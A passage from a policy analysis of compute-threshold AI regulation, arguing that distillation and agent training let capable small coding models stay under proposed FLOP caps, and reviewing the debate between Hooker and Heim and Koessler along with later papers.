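
Below that level, small agents could keep improving for some time. Kimi K2.5, with a trillion parameters, is already public, and the copies can't be recalled by treaty. SWE-Gym's practice tasks and any saved trajectory sets would also remain, and anyone with a teacher model could replace sets that were lost. Generating the 5.5 billion tokens of mini-coder's training data took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which sixteen H100s could do in about seven hours at a tenth of their top speed. The draft's training limits don't apply to this step, because generating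 text doesn't change a model's parameters. The draft would also allow companies to keep running existing closed models, some of which could continue to serve as teachers.

The 10²³ limit on further training leaves a lot of room as well. For a model with 30 billion active parameters, it allows:

10²³ ÷ (6 × 3 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 560 billion tokens

That is about a hundred times as much text as Olmedo used. Even the 10²² FLOP that needs no approval would cover ten times Olmedo's amount. The articles that set these limits apply them to each run and have no rule for adding successive runs together, so a developer might try to split a large run into several small ones.

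Many small models still score well below the teacher models they learned from, so better training could improve them a great deal without a new teacher. Reinforcement learning, which needs no teacher, could improve some of them further. A cap on training compute would therefore do little at first to slow the spread of abilities that public models already have. The longer governments wait to adopt a cap, the stronger the public teacher models will be when it takes effect.

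### Compute as a first filter

Other critics doubt that compute is a good measure of risk. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) examines whether risk changes at a particular amount of compute and concludes that the thresholds in use are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that people overestimate how well they can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. No model in use at the time had reached the threshold in the US order, so she thinks that threshold reflected beliefs about future models more than known harms.

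SWE-Llama 13B and gpt-oss-20b took similar amounts of compute to train but differ widely in skill, which supports part of Hooker's case. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer that draws on her essay, recommends thresholds that change over time and clearer rules for counting FLOP.

Heim and Koessler agree that compute is a crude measure. More compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, lower error tends to improve its abilities, and greater abilities tend to raise the risk, but each of these relationships is imprecise. They defend compute thresholds as a first filter because regulators can estimate compute before training starts, outsiders can check it, and small developers stay exempt. Models above the threshold then undergo closer testing, which determines the safety measures the developer must take. Heim and Koessler think Hooker misrepresents existing laws, which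 mostly use thresholds this way.

Their defence is weaker for small agents. Once a stronger model exists, a developer can often use distillation to get roughly the same abilities with less compute, which they say a developer can't simply choose to do. They would also count only pre-training compute, because measuring every fine-tuned version would be a heavy burden. Yet they cite estimates that later training can improve a model as much as using 5 to 20 times more compute would. Most of mini-coder-4b's score almost certainly came from agent training that added far too little compute for any practical threshold to detect.

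Later work hasn't settled the dispute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) still treats thresholds as a simple, if imprecise, way to select models for scrutiny. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that distillation, cheap fine-tuning and extra computation during use can keep a capable model under a training threshold. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) had predicted that progress in hardware and software would gradually weaken many such rules.

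Regulators also face pressure to raise their thresholds. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median projection of 165 models above the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold by the end of 2028. An agency that can't examine that many may want a higher threshold, while falling compute requirements are a reason for a lower one. Heim and Koessler recognise both pressures and say it isn't obvious whether thresholds should rise or fall.

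A filter can still be useful if it misses most small agents, but a ban is less likely to be. If dangerous abilities usually appear first in the largest models, as Pilz and colleagues expect, regulators who test those models will learn what smaller ones may soon be able to do. There will be exceptions. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, a specialised model that predicts protein structures, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, and that similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon. Regulators may also get little warning, since the best small open-weight model trailed the closed models on DeepSWE by a year at most.
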